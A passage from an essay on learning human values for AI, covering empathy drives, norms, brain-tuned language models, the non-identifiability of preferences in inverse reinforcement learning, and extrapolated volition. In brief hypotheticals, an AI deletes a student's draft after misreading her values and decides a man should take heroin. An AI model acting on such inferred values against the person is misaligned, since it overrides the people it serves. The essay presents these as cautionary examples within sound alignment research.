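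Byrnes and Millidge disagree most directly about empathy. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) argues that a brain that has learned to feel bad about its own injuries should also feel bad about similar injuries in others, so empathy did not have to evolve separately for its social benefits. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that one's own injury and someone else's are not very similar, and that brains are good at attaching different feelings to things that resemble each other, such as tofu and feta. On his account, people would soon learn that somebody else's stubbed toe does not hurt them, and any accidental empathy would disappear.

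Engineers might get empathy in a machine with almost no extra work if Millidge is right, but they have to write the drive themselves if Byrnes is right. Psychopaths are some evidence for Byrnes, because they generally hear the same moral talk as everybody else and it does not make them care. What makes people feel guilty differs between societies, which is evidence for Millidge. Perhaps people need an innate drive to care at all, and culture then strongly influences whom and what they care about, in which case an engineer would have to get both the drive and the cultural influence right.

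### Norms people state and norms they absorb

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) also emphasise social learning, but they start from approval and disapproval between strangers. On their definition, a behaviour is a norm if people throughout a society customarily encourage it or discourage the alternative. They model a person as having something like a language model in her head. It takes in her situation and memories and predicts what someone like her would do next, and she then does it.

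Their theory divides norms by whether the community has standard words for them. Laws and proverbs are explicit norms. How close to stand to someone in conversation is an implicit norm, because people notice when a stranger stands too close but give different distances when asked, or just hold up their hands. The theory also proposes how the brain deals with each:

- An explicit norm works like an instruction in a language model's prompt. The person recalls it, probably with her hippocampus, and it influences her decision while she has it in mind. A beginner at a new card game has little else to go on.
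- An implicit norm is already part of the network that makes the prediction, probably in the prefrontal cortex, so she does not need to recall anything.
- With practice, and with the replay of memories during sleep, an explicit norm can turn into an implicit one.

Explicit and implicit norms sometimes conflict. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but everybody drives at 75, a driver might obey the limit one day and follow the traffic the next. Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to prevail in most conflicts in private, while a law can prevail if the state enforces it. These are predictions about what people do, so they don't help an engineer decide which norm a machine ought to follow.

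Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, fit the theory fairly well. One told a staff member that she was much less pretty than someone else. Such patients can behave properly with effort, but they often fail. This is what we would expect if they had lost the implicit norm and had to keep recalling the explicit one.

The patients with hippocampal damage were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several, which might also fit the theory. If they had trouble recalling a rule about saving the greater number, that rule would have done less to counter an implicit aversion to harm. But adults have known the rule for decades, so under the theory it should no longer depend on the hippocampus.

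Leibo and colleagues also attribute moral dumbfounding to implicit norms, but this explanation fits less well because dumbfounded people can usually state the rule but not justify it.

The theory supplies only a local standard of error, since what counts as inappropriate depends on what the community disapproves of. Leibo and colleagues recognise that this can have bad results, since some groups condemn stealing from members but permit stealing from outsiders, and shared disapproval can sustain bad customs as well as good ones. They take no position on whether any moral truths are universal. They want people who disagree to be able to live together, and they suspect that a search for the values everybody "really" shares would end with one group imposing its own.

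That worry is reasonable, but a machine that faithfully followed local norms would fit in among slave-owners. On this account, a lone abolitionist cannot change the norm but a large enough group acting together can, so the machine would presumably join the abolitionists only when they had nearly won.

### Training language models on brain recordings

Each of these accounts relies on guesses about what the brain is doing. Some researchers have tried to avoid such guesses by training language models directly on brain recordings.

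Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried this with moral judgement. They used fMRI recordings from a 2013 study by Koster-Hale and colleagues, in which participants read about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated each on a four-point scale. Karpov and colleagues trained four small language models, the largest with 864 million parameters, to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions, to answer common-sense moral questions from a test called ETHICS, or to do both.

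The researchers tested whether the training had made three of the models more brain-like by using each model's internal activity to predict brain recordings they had held back. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the real recordings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Score before training | Score after training on ETHICS and brain data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
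| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

No version of the training improved the scores significantly, and adding brain data did not consistently improve the models' answers to the moral questions. The researchers included visual regions as a control, expecting no improvement there, but the models predicted the regions of interest no better than the visual regions. Even the modest correlations in the table may therefore have little to do with morality.

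The experiment doesn't rule out the method, since the models were tiny by current standards, and Karpov and colleagues concluded that the field needs much more data on moral reasoning. Related work outside morality has gone better. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) reports that training on brain recordings improved how well three families of speech models represent meaning. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) took the opposite route, reporting that the language model GPT-2 XL predicted readers' brain activity better after training on material about social situations.

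Brain recordings remain scarce even for ordinary reading. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses data from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio programme, which it describes as among the largest public datasets per participant. The *Harry Potter* recordings last about 40 minutes each. To collect as much data on moral judgement, researchers would need participants willing to judge cases in a scanner for that long.

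A model that matched a person's brain more closely would also reproduce that person's prejudices, so better recordings would not separate values from errors. If Byrnes's theory is right, recordings of the cortex would also be incomplete, because they show what a person has learned, while the drives that guided that learning are in small structures deep in the brain.

### The same drives in different lives

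Even if Byrnes has identified the right circuit and an engineer copies it perfectly, the copy could turn out like a slave-owner or an abolitionist, since the two presumably had much the same drives.

In Byrnes's theory, sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and helping is only one way to end the unpleasantness. A slave-owner could instead look away, or come to see the slave as an enemy, as unimportant, as not really a person, or as perfectly content. *Social drives 1* describes all of these as responses that sympathy itself motivates. Removing the pleasure people take in their enemies' suffering would therefore leave this kind of indifference in place, because it comes from sympathy, which Byrnes wants to keep. Favouritism would remain too, since sympathy and approval both work mainly for friends and idols.

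He does not claim that copying the drives is enough. He warns against copying human instincts slavishly, since they have always operated in a human body, within a human culture and at human speed. He also thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would not be enough. But engineers would have some advantages over parents. They could use software that recognises faces and speech to control whom the machine sympathises with, and they could choose whose approval it wants, while parents cannot stop their teenagers from choosing bad role models. Millidge makes a similar point about culture, which developers could control by selecting the text a machine learns from.

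These replies show how to avoid some bad results, but the engineer must decide who deserves sympathy and who deserves admiration. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards an AGI that cares about people, and treats animals well only to the extent people want it to. Anyone who thinks animal suffering matters in its own right will consider this a serious error, and they couldn't resolve the disagreement by examining the circuit.

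Leaving out the hostile drives might also do harm. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people who punished unfairness showed activity in a brain region associated with reward, and the more active the region was, the more satisfaction they appeared to feel. If people stand up to bullies partly because they enjoy seeing them suffer, a machine without that enjoyment might be slower to defend the victims. Byrnes could answer that the desire for approval also leads people to enforce norms. Either way, as with Yudkowsky's worry about love and friendship, an engineer may not know what a drive contributes until after leaving it out.

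His most general defence of the approach is that humans are the only available example. If people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines should be able to as well, and if people can't, no plan would have worked. This argument gives engineers a reason to start from human drives, but it is less helpful for choosing among the very different people those drives have produced. Few of those people ever had as much power as such a machine might have.

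The machine would also keep learning after its makers had finished with it, which Byrnes finds especially troubling. If the makers permanently fix some of its values, such as opposition to torture, those values may fit badly once the world has changed, and the makers will have ruled out moral progress on those points. An engineer in a slave-owning society, for example, might well have fixed the right to own slaves. If the makers fix no values, they can't predict which ones the machine will develop later. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable.

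## Why behaviour cannot show whether a pattern is a principle or an error

Every way of building a copy has left somebody to decide which parts of a person to keep. Muehlhauser suggested keeping the planning system, and Byrnes would leave out the hostile drives, but neither got his rule from watching what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching people, however long it lasts, would not settle the matter, even for an observer who could predict everything a person will ever do.

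### Policy, planner and reward function

Their proof belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what someone is aiming at from how they act. It describes a person with three objects:

- The policy, π, lists what the person does in every possible situation. An observer can see nothing else.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how good it is. It stands in for the person's values.
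- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's reasoning, along with her biases, false beliefs and slips.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's behaviour π if together they produce it, that is, if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find p and R, which is a little like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name both.

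The first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any values. For example, if a woman spends her life rescuing children, her behaviour is consistent with wanting children to drown and being very bad at getting what she wants.

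More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. A harmless one is that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best action unchanged. If a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments removes most of the others. The ambiguity in the proof remains, because she may be irrational in ways the observer does not know about.

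Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a worst case. If an AI has to act on someone's behalf without knowing anything about how rational she is, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Everitt and colleagues had proved nearly the same result in 2017. In the reports published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee advised the pair to emphasise their other result, about simplicity.

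### Why the simplest explanation is not the reasonable one

Silly theories that fit all the data are easy to invent in any science. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives the example of tiny invisible angels who push every particle exactly where general relativity predicts. Any experiment that counted against the angels would also count against relativity. Physicists ignore the angels because relativity is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor. We might expect the same preference to rule out the theory that the rescuer secretly wants children to drown.

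Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
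2. A programmer who has the policy can turn it into any of three absurd pairs with a few more lines. In one, the person values nothing and the planner outputs her policy anyway. In another, she is perfectly rational and her only value is doing exactly what she does. In the last, she most dislikes exactly what she does, and she always picks the action she most dislikes.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
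4. A reasonable pair, one that separates her values from her biases roughly as people would, needs extra information about which behaviour is biased and by how much. This makes it more complex than the absurd ones.

They argue for the last step but do not prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable pair would have to specify its strength for each product and each person. People also disagree about what is irrational. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A programmer cannot work out whose judgement to follow from a complete record of someone's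 behaviour.

One referee found the assumption behind this step strong and poorly justified, but raised their score after reading the authors' explanation. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name, but they would need to know that pair first.

Another part of the result does not depend on step 4. If we reverse every reward in the reasonable pair and also reverse the planner's aim, the two changes cancel. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, even if human ideas about bias turn out to be simpler than Armstrong and Mindermann think.

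One repair they considered, penalising programs that take a long time to run, doesn't help. Another, requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, would exclude the three absurd pairs but allow mixtures of them. In one such mixture, the person values nothing in half of all situations and values whatever she does in the rest.

A physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions as everybody else, so the mistake would do no harm. A mistake about values matters much more, because an AI would act on it. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a man who drinks coffee without really wanting it, perhaps because he can't wake up otherwise. An AI might correctly treat drinking the coffee as a mistake. It might also decide that he is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he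 had tried it.

### One near child and several distant ones

The same problem arises with values that nobody would call absurd. Suppose researchers repeatedly ask the woman in the drowning case to choose between one child nearby and two far away, and she saves the near child 90% of the time. Let a distant life be worth 1 to her and a near life *w*. Let *b* be a bias, an extra pull towards the near child that does not reflect what she values. The logistic formula from the model of moral learning then gives:

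P(saves the near child) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* − 2 + *b*)))

For this to equal 90%, *w* − 2 + *b* must be about 2.2, so *w* + *b* = 4.2. Her choices determine the sum but not how to divide it. Two of the many possible readings are:

- **Reading A:** *w* = 4.2 and *b* = 0. A near life matters more to her than four distant ones, and she is following an implicit principle.
- **Reading B:** *w* = 1 and *b* = 3.2. All lives matter equally to her, and the sight of the near child distorts her choice.

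If the researchers add a third distant child, both readings predict that she will save the near child 77% of the time. But an AI that acts on her values has to choose between the readings. Under A, it should save the near child, who is worth 4.2 against the distant children's total of 3. Under B, it should save the three distant children, who are worth 3 in total against the near child's 1.

The researchers might try changing the number of near children. With *n* near children and *m* distant ones, the term *w* − 2 + *b* becomes *n* × *w* − *m* + *b*, and the readings finally make different predictions:

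| Choice | Saves near, reading A | Saves near, reading B with a fixed bias | Saves near, reading B with a bias of 3.2 per near child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 near or 2 distant | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 near or 3 distant | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 near or 5 distant | 97% | 55% | 97% |

If she saves the two near children 97% of the time, that seems to support reading A, but B can also explain it if two frightened children nearby exert twice the pull of one (last column). The experiment separates *w* from *b* only if the researchers assume that the bias does not grow with the number of near children. They can't check this assumption from her choices, because a growing bias and a genuine concern for near lives produce the same ones.

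A rate of 55% would not be decisive either. A defender of her principle could say that she values each life at 1 and adds 3.2 for not abandoning the people around her, however many there are. The numbers are the same as in reading B with a fixed bias, but the 3.2 now represents a duty to those nearby instead of a bias.

### Mistakes are dispositions too

The philosopher Saul Kripke made a parallel argument about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, a man who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says he should have answered 5, because by "plus" he has always meant "quus". Quus gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57, and 5 in all other cases. Every sum the man had done before fits both rules.

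The natural reply is that he was disposed all along to say 125 if asked. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Some people, for example, regularly forget to carry when they add long numbers. If the rule someone follows is whatever matches their dispositions, these people are following a strange rule of their own without error. Counting only the answers they would give when nothing interferes with their judgement doesn't solve the problem, because to say what counts as interference, one must already know which answers are correct, and that depends on the rule.

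The linguist's distinction between competence and performance is circular in the same way unless somebody can identify slips independently. The woman is disposed to save the near child whether this is her principle or her mistake. A complete list of what she would do in other cases would only add more dispositions, each of which could also be a principle or a mistake.

Kripke went further than Armstrong and Mindermann by denying that any fact about the man's mind or brain could settle which rule he meant. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. David Lewis, for example, held that addition is a better interpretation than quus because it is more natural. This argument resembles Occam's razor and is quite convincing for arithmetic, but when we infer values, the simplest pairs of values and decision procedure are the absurd ones.

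### Learning biases from data

People judge one another's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Several lines of research try to use as few of them as possible.

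*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work. An AI that wrongly attributed her behaviour to overvaluing short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that she can do it again. Shah and colleagues wanted a program to learn the planner, meaning how a person turns goals into actions, from data, so that nobody would have to list the biases in advance.

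A test of the idea used simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily diverted by small rewards along the way. A neural network was trained to learn both how an agent planned and what its goals were.

The program needed two kinds of assumption. One was that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, which Shah and colleagues admit is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. By itself it leaves the reversed pair in play, so they added either that the agent is close to rational or that the programmer already knows its rewards in some tasks. They also ran a version that had no such addition. For an agent that planned perfectly, the results were:

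| Version of the program | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Share of the possible reward earned by acting on the inferred values |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a near-rational planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Makes no such assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The version that predicted the agent better had learned almost nothing useful about the agent's values. It earned the same 2.6% with all 12 simulated agents, so the values it inferred apparently depended very little on which agent it had watched. This looks much like the absurd pair in which the planner alone explains the behaviour. The program failed in this way even though simulated agents on a grid are far simpler than people.

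Neither additional assumption is neutral about morality. Assuming that the woman is close to rational by her own values makes the 90% rate favour reading A, but it also makes every steady habit look like a principle, including a slave-owner's. The other assumption is that her values are known in some cases, so that her biases can be learned from those, but somebody must first decide what she values when one child is near and another is far.

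Economists have a related problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone do not reveal how much people discount the future, what they value and what they believe. One solution is to treat the values as known. For example, if researchers assume that a tennis player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, they can use her choices to study her beliefs. Assuming that players want to win is sensible for most athletes, though some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919. Moral choices have no score that researchers could use in the same way.

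### Intervening instead of watching

An observer might learn more by interfering. In Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, an AI watches someone choose repeatedly between slot machines, without seeing what the machines pay. Suppose one machine pays half the time and the player mistakes a fifth of her losses for wins. She then experiences a win 60% of the time:

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

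Her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of a clear-sighted player whose machine pays 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI can't distinguish the two players from their choices alone, however many it observes.

The AI could instead make one machine lose several times in a row. A clear-sighted player will eventually give up on it. A player with confirmation bias who trusts the machine will see many of the losses as wins and keep playing it. If the biased player is confident enough at the start, a finite run of forced losses can tell the two players apart as reliably as the researchers want.

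The test fails for some other biases. For example, a player who always recognises a loss but overlooks some of her wins will react to forced losses just as a player who recognises every win and loss does. Nobody has yet shown whether an AI could detect confirmation bias from behaviour alone.

The test also relies on assumptions about what the player wants and what form her bias takes. The model assumes she cares only about payouts, but a real person who keeps playing a losing machine may like the lights and the company, and researchers using this test would mistake her enjoyment for bias. Interventions are more promising for beliefs about facts. Researchers could show the woman that distant rescues succeed as often as near ones and see whether her choices change. If she still prefers the near child, they still have to divide the 4.2 between *w* and *b*.

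### Statements and regret

Asking her would not settle which reading is right either. The theorem applies to a person's whole policy, which covers everything she does, including what she says when questioned and whether she cries about her choice later. She has already said that distance does not matter, and she may regret her choice. Both facts seem to favour reading B, but they also fit reading A. She might have said this because it sounds fair, and she might regret the distant children's deaths without thinking she chose wrongly.

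An engineer who uses a person's words as evidence has to assume that people report their values accurately under certain conditions, perhaps when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Most people would accept something like this, and would not expect the same honesty in a courtroom or an election debate. But the conditions are hard to write down precisely enough for a machine, because people recognise them easily but cannot fully define them.

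Regret is an unreliable sign of error because people can also feel bad about acting on their principles. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, and an AI that trusted his guilt would conclude that he should have turned Jim in. Unpleasant feelings also don't always mean that people reject what causes them, since people pay to watch films that frighten them.

Combining choices, statements and regret should allow weaker assumptions than relying on any one of them. The three usually agree in everyday life, and an engineer who uses them together needs to assume only that they seldom all go wrong in the same way. But they do all go wrong when a society teaches the error. A slave-owner might buy slaves, defend slavery and feel no regret. The three may also disagree in situations unlike any people have met, and a powerful AI could well create such situations.

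### Assumptions that are slightly wrong

An engineer could accept that some assumption is unavoidable and choose a plausible one. In the drowning case, suppose the engineer decides that nearness biases the woman and tries to estimate the size of that bias, *b*. A fairly small error in the estimate would reverse the verdict on her choice. If *b* is 2.0, a near life is worth 2.2 to her, and she is right by her own values to save one near child instead of two distant ones. If *b* is 2.4, a near life is worth 1.8 to her, and she is wrong.

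Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied this question in a general framework, where a program infers a person's values from her behaviour using a mistaken assumption about how one leads to the other. The program chooses the values that would have produced her behaviour if the assumption were true. The assumption is robust if these values are guaranteed to be close enough to her real ones.

"Close enough" needs careful definition. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but not the ranking of policies, while two reward functions with very similar numbers can rank policies in opposite orders. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) therefore examined whether the inferred and real values agree on the best policies, or on the ranking of all policies. This could not distinguish a small mistake from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity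 of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) used a measure of distance instead, and concluded that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred values.

This result shows that errors about people can be large, but not that they usually will be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who also found large errors but could reduce them by making the model of behaviour more accurate. So psychology can help an engineer who has already decided what counts as a bias. Skalse and Abate do not expect any model of behaviour to be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

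### Looking inside the brain

All these results concern behaviour, whereas Porter's recipe started from the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that looking inside an agent can reveal more than watching it. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins, rather than folding and giving up the hand. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better.

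If Alice were a computer program, somebody could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions make the same move, but their code shows that the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose.

That reading depends on the labels in the code. The programmer has named one variable as the chance of winning, and a reader has to trust that the name is accurate. Neurons have no such labels. A full physical description of the woman's brain would list cells, connections and chemical signals, but no preferences. Somebody would have to add a rule for which physical states count as preferring one thing to another.

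Programmers turn goals into physical machines, and we can work backwards from a machine to its goal if it carries out that goal perfectly. But a flawed machine built for one goal can be physically identical to a flawed machine built for another. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 23 degrees. It may have been designed to do that, or it may have been designed to keep the room at 20 but have a sensor that reads three degrees too low. The wiring could be the same in both cases, and we would normally tell which it was by checking the number on the dial or asking the manufacturer.

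Kripke said much the same about calculating machines. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do, and an engineer can't tell that from how it moves. Nobody designed the woman, and although evolution shaped her brain, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals differ from evolution's.

Brain data can still narrow the options once somebody supplies a rule for telling values from errors. A scan might show that the near child provoked a strong emotional response, which the woman then failed to override. This finding supports reading B if such responses interfere with her judgement, and reading A if they are how she cares about people. June Ku has proposed more detailed rules for reading values from a brain, but any such rules must include a view of what makes a state a value rather than an error. The woman has no manufacturer to ask, so the most obvious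 source of that view is her own opinion of how she ought to judge.

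## Taking the standard of correction from the person's own mind

An engineer who lets the woman in the drowning case set her own standards does not have to tell her what is right. Her preference for the near child counts as a principle if she would keep it after reflection, and as an error otherwise. This still relies on the normative assumption that a person's own reflection is the right standard, but most people would accept that more readily than a programmer's opinion. The engineer must find out what her standards are and what they imply, since she may never have worked out either.

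### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky illustrates the main idea of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with Fred, who is choosing between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition, as opposed to his decision to take box A. A friend who gave him box A would be doing what he asked but not helping him.

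Fred needs only one extra fact. For harder questions, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what people would want if:

- they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- they thought faster, which also covers thinking more intelligently;
- they were more the people they wished they were;
- they had grown up farther together, so that the result includes what people learn from one another, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

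The third condition does the most to separate principles from errors. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by his plan, so it leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

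Fred's case is easy because he is ashamed of the right thing. The same method would give the opposite result for a man who was proud of his hatred and embarrassed by his scruples. Huckleberry Finn comes close to this, because he feels guilty about helping Jim. If he had been more the person he wished he were, he might have turned Jim in. The method's other conditions could still prevent this, since a Huck who knew more might have wished to be a different person.

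Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far the AI should trust its own extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short for the diamond, since Fred would agree at once, and longer for Steve, since Fred would need a lot of persuading.

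All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about making something happen. Yudkowsky wanted it to listen more readily to a predicted "no" than to a predicted "yes". If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

The word "coherent" refers to agreement between different people's volitions. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and unmuddled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60%, so a majority vote would not settle the matter. This would have given the few opponents of slavery in 1800 more influence than their numbers alone would have, provided that the slave-owners were muddled, but some slave-owners had strong and fairly consistent views.

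The essay explains what the AI should look for but not how to compute it. Yudkowsky writes that the AI does "something complicated" to get from a scan of Fred's brain to a statement of his volition.

### Being wrong about one's own morality

If Fred's standards decide what counts as his error, it may seem that he can't be wrong about morality. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* answers that people know their own standards imperfectly, and it gives several ways in which Bob could be mistaken in thinking that abortion is wrong. The simplest is a false belief about fetuses, but others go deeper:

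- Bob has thought up a general rule about what makes something a person while he was confused about consciousness. With a better understanding, he would have chosen a different rule.
- Bob no longer accepts his Christian upbringing as a source of moral guidance, but it still affects how he weighs the arguments, and he hasn't noticed.
- Bob believes that God's word determines what is right. Yudkowsky thinks accurate knowledge of the universe would destroy this belief, along with the moral rules Bob has based on it.

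The influence of Bob's Christian upbringing is the clearest case of an error by a person's own standards. It is an error because Bob himself has rejected that influence, whether or not anyone else disapproves of it. A man who valued the same upbringing would not be mistaken to let it influence him.

Bob's belief about God is harder to classify. Yudkowsky treats it as an opinion about what makes things right, which a deeper standard in Bob's mind would correct. But obedience to God might be Bob's deepest standard, in which case removing it would replace his morality instead of correcting it. Correcting people by their own standards therefore requires a way to tell those standards from their opinions about them.

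### Taking the method from the mind as well

Yudkowsky chose the conditions for extrapolation himself. Porter wanted to take the method, too, from people's innate cognitive architecture, not from their opinions about metaethics, which are often confused. This was meant to keep a programmer's idea of good reflection from replacing everybody else's.

He meant the way a person actually decides, as a causal process in her brain, whatever she believes about how she decides. The task is then to find out how her values would change if she revised them according to the ideals implicit in that process. Porter concluded that the right method could vary from one kind of mind to another. One mind might settle its conflicts by looking for consistency and another by deferring to its elders, and each would need a different kind of extrapolation.

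This answers the objection about confused opinions, but it creates a regress. Researchers need a method for reading someone's ideals from her brain, and there may be more than one. If they also read the choice between these methods from her brain, they need another method for doing that. Porter conceded the point and left when and how the regress ends as a research question.

Yudkowsky's practical answer to a similar problem was for the programmers to write a satisfactory first definition of volition, then use it to work out what definition people would prefer. He called this first version the "initial dynamic" and expected it to rewrite itself, perhaps into something quite different. The programmers could then make mistakes without imposing them on everyone forever.

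But the first definition has to be good enough to recognise a better one. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting points could lead to different final definitions, each best by its own criterion. He didn't mind this, as long as people ended up with a nice place to live. Someone who cares which final definition is right will find this less satisfying.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku has made the most detailed attempt to turn this idea into a program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) introduced her project, MetaEthical.AI, which defines an ethical goal for an AI in computer code. She described it as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Her program cannot be run either, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult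 human brain, in fine physical detail.

The program first has to find a mind in the brain model. It looks for a decision algorithm, which describes a person in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices, together with a translation from physical brain states into those terms. The translation has to keep pace with the brain. If the program lets the brain run and then translates the result, it should get the same answer as when it translates first and then runs the decision algorithm:

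translation of (the brain's next state) = next step of the algorithm from (translation of the brain's current state)

Many algorithms might pass this test. In a later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku lists further requirements. The best algorithm compresses the description of how the brain changes over time. It has consistent probabilities, chooses means that suit its ends, and explains as much of the brain's activity as possible.

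These requirements are partly a matter of charity, which in philosophy means interpreting people as making sense where possible. Charity should exclude the theory that a lifelong rescuer wants children to drown but is very bad at getting what she wants. A preference for shorter theories would not exclude it on its own. Charity is also a normative assumption, as we should expect from the proof about planners and rewards. It may even favour the view that the woman in the drowning case really values one nearby life more than four distant ones, because that would make her choices rational.

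Ku can accept this because her program has a second stage. A first-order utility function scores outcomes, such as who survives, and a higher-order utility function scores ways of valuing and deciding. For example, a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has a first-order preference for smoking and a higher-order preference against having that desire. Similarly, the woman may value near lives more and also hold a standard by which she shouldn't.

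The program then looks for the person's "rational utility function", the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions of its values. Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The program instead simulates every way the person might continue from now on and combines the values of these possible future selves. It weights each future self by how well its decisions meet the person's higher-order standards, how free it is of distortion, and how likely it is.

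The outline describes this weighting in words. For a simple illustration, suppose that each factor is a number between 0 and 1, and that the program multiplies them. With invented numbers for three of the woman's possible futures, the result might be:

| Possible future | Meets her standards | Free of distortion | Likelihood | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She compares many cases and decides that distance does not matter | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 74% |
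| She moves to a village, grows fond of her neighbours and decides that near lives matter more | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 25% |
| She has a stroke and stops caring about children | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1% |

The village is her most likely future, but it gets only a quarter of the weight because the program counts her new fondness as a distortion.

To combine different people's wishes about the same events, the program must know what their thoughts refer to. One reader of Ku's work doubted that a brain alone could provide this information. A thermostat's switch might control a heater or an air conditioner, and nothing inside the thermostat shows which. Ku replied that the simplest minds refer only to their own sensations, while more complex minds can refer to outside things by reasoning about them, for example as the cause of certain sensations. What a thought refers to still depends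 on the world, but the description used to identify it is in the head.

A "social welfare function" then finds something like the centre of gravity of everyone's rational utility functions. In the first version, these functions only ranked outcomes from best to worst. Another reader noticed that a ranking does not show how to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. For example, if everybody ranks saving two children above saving one, and saving one above saving none, we still don't know whether they would rather save one for certain or toss a coin to save both or neither. Ku accepted the objection and said people's preferences would have to cover such gambles too.

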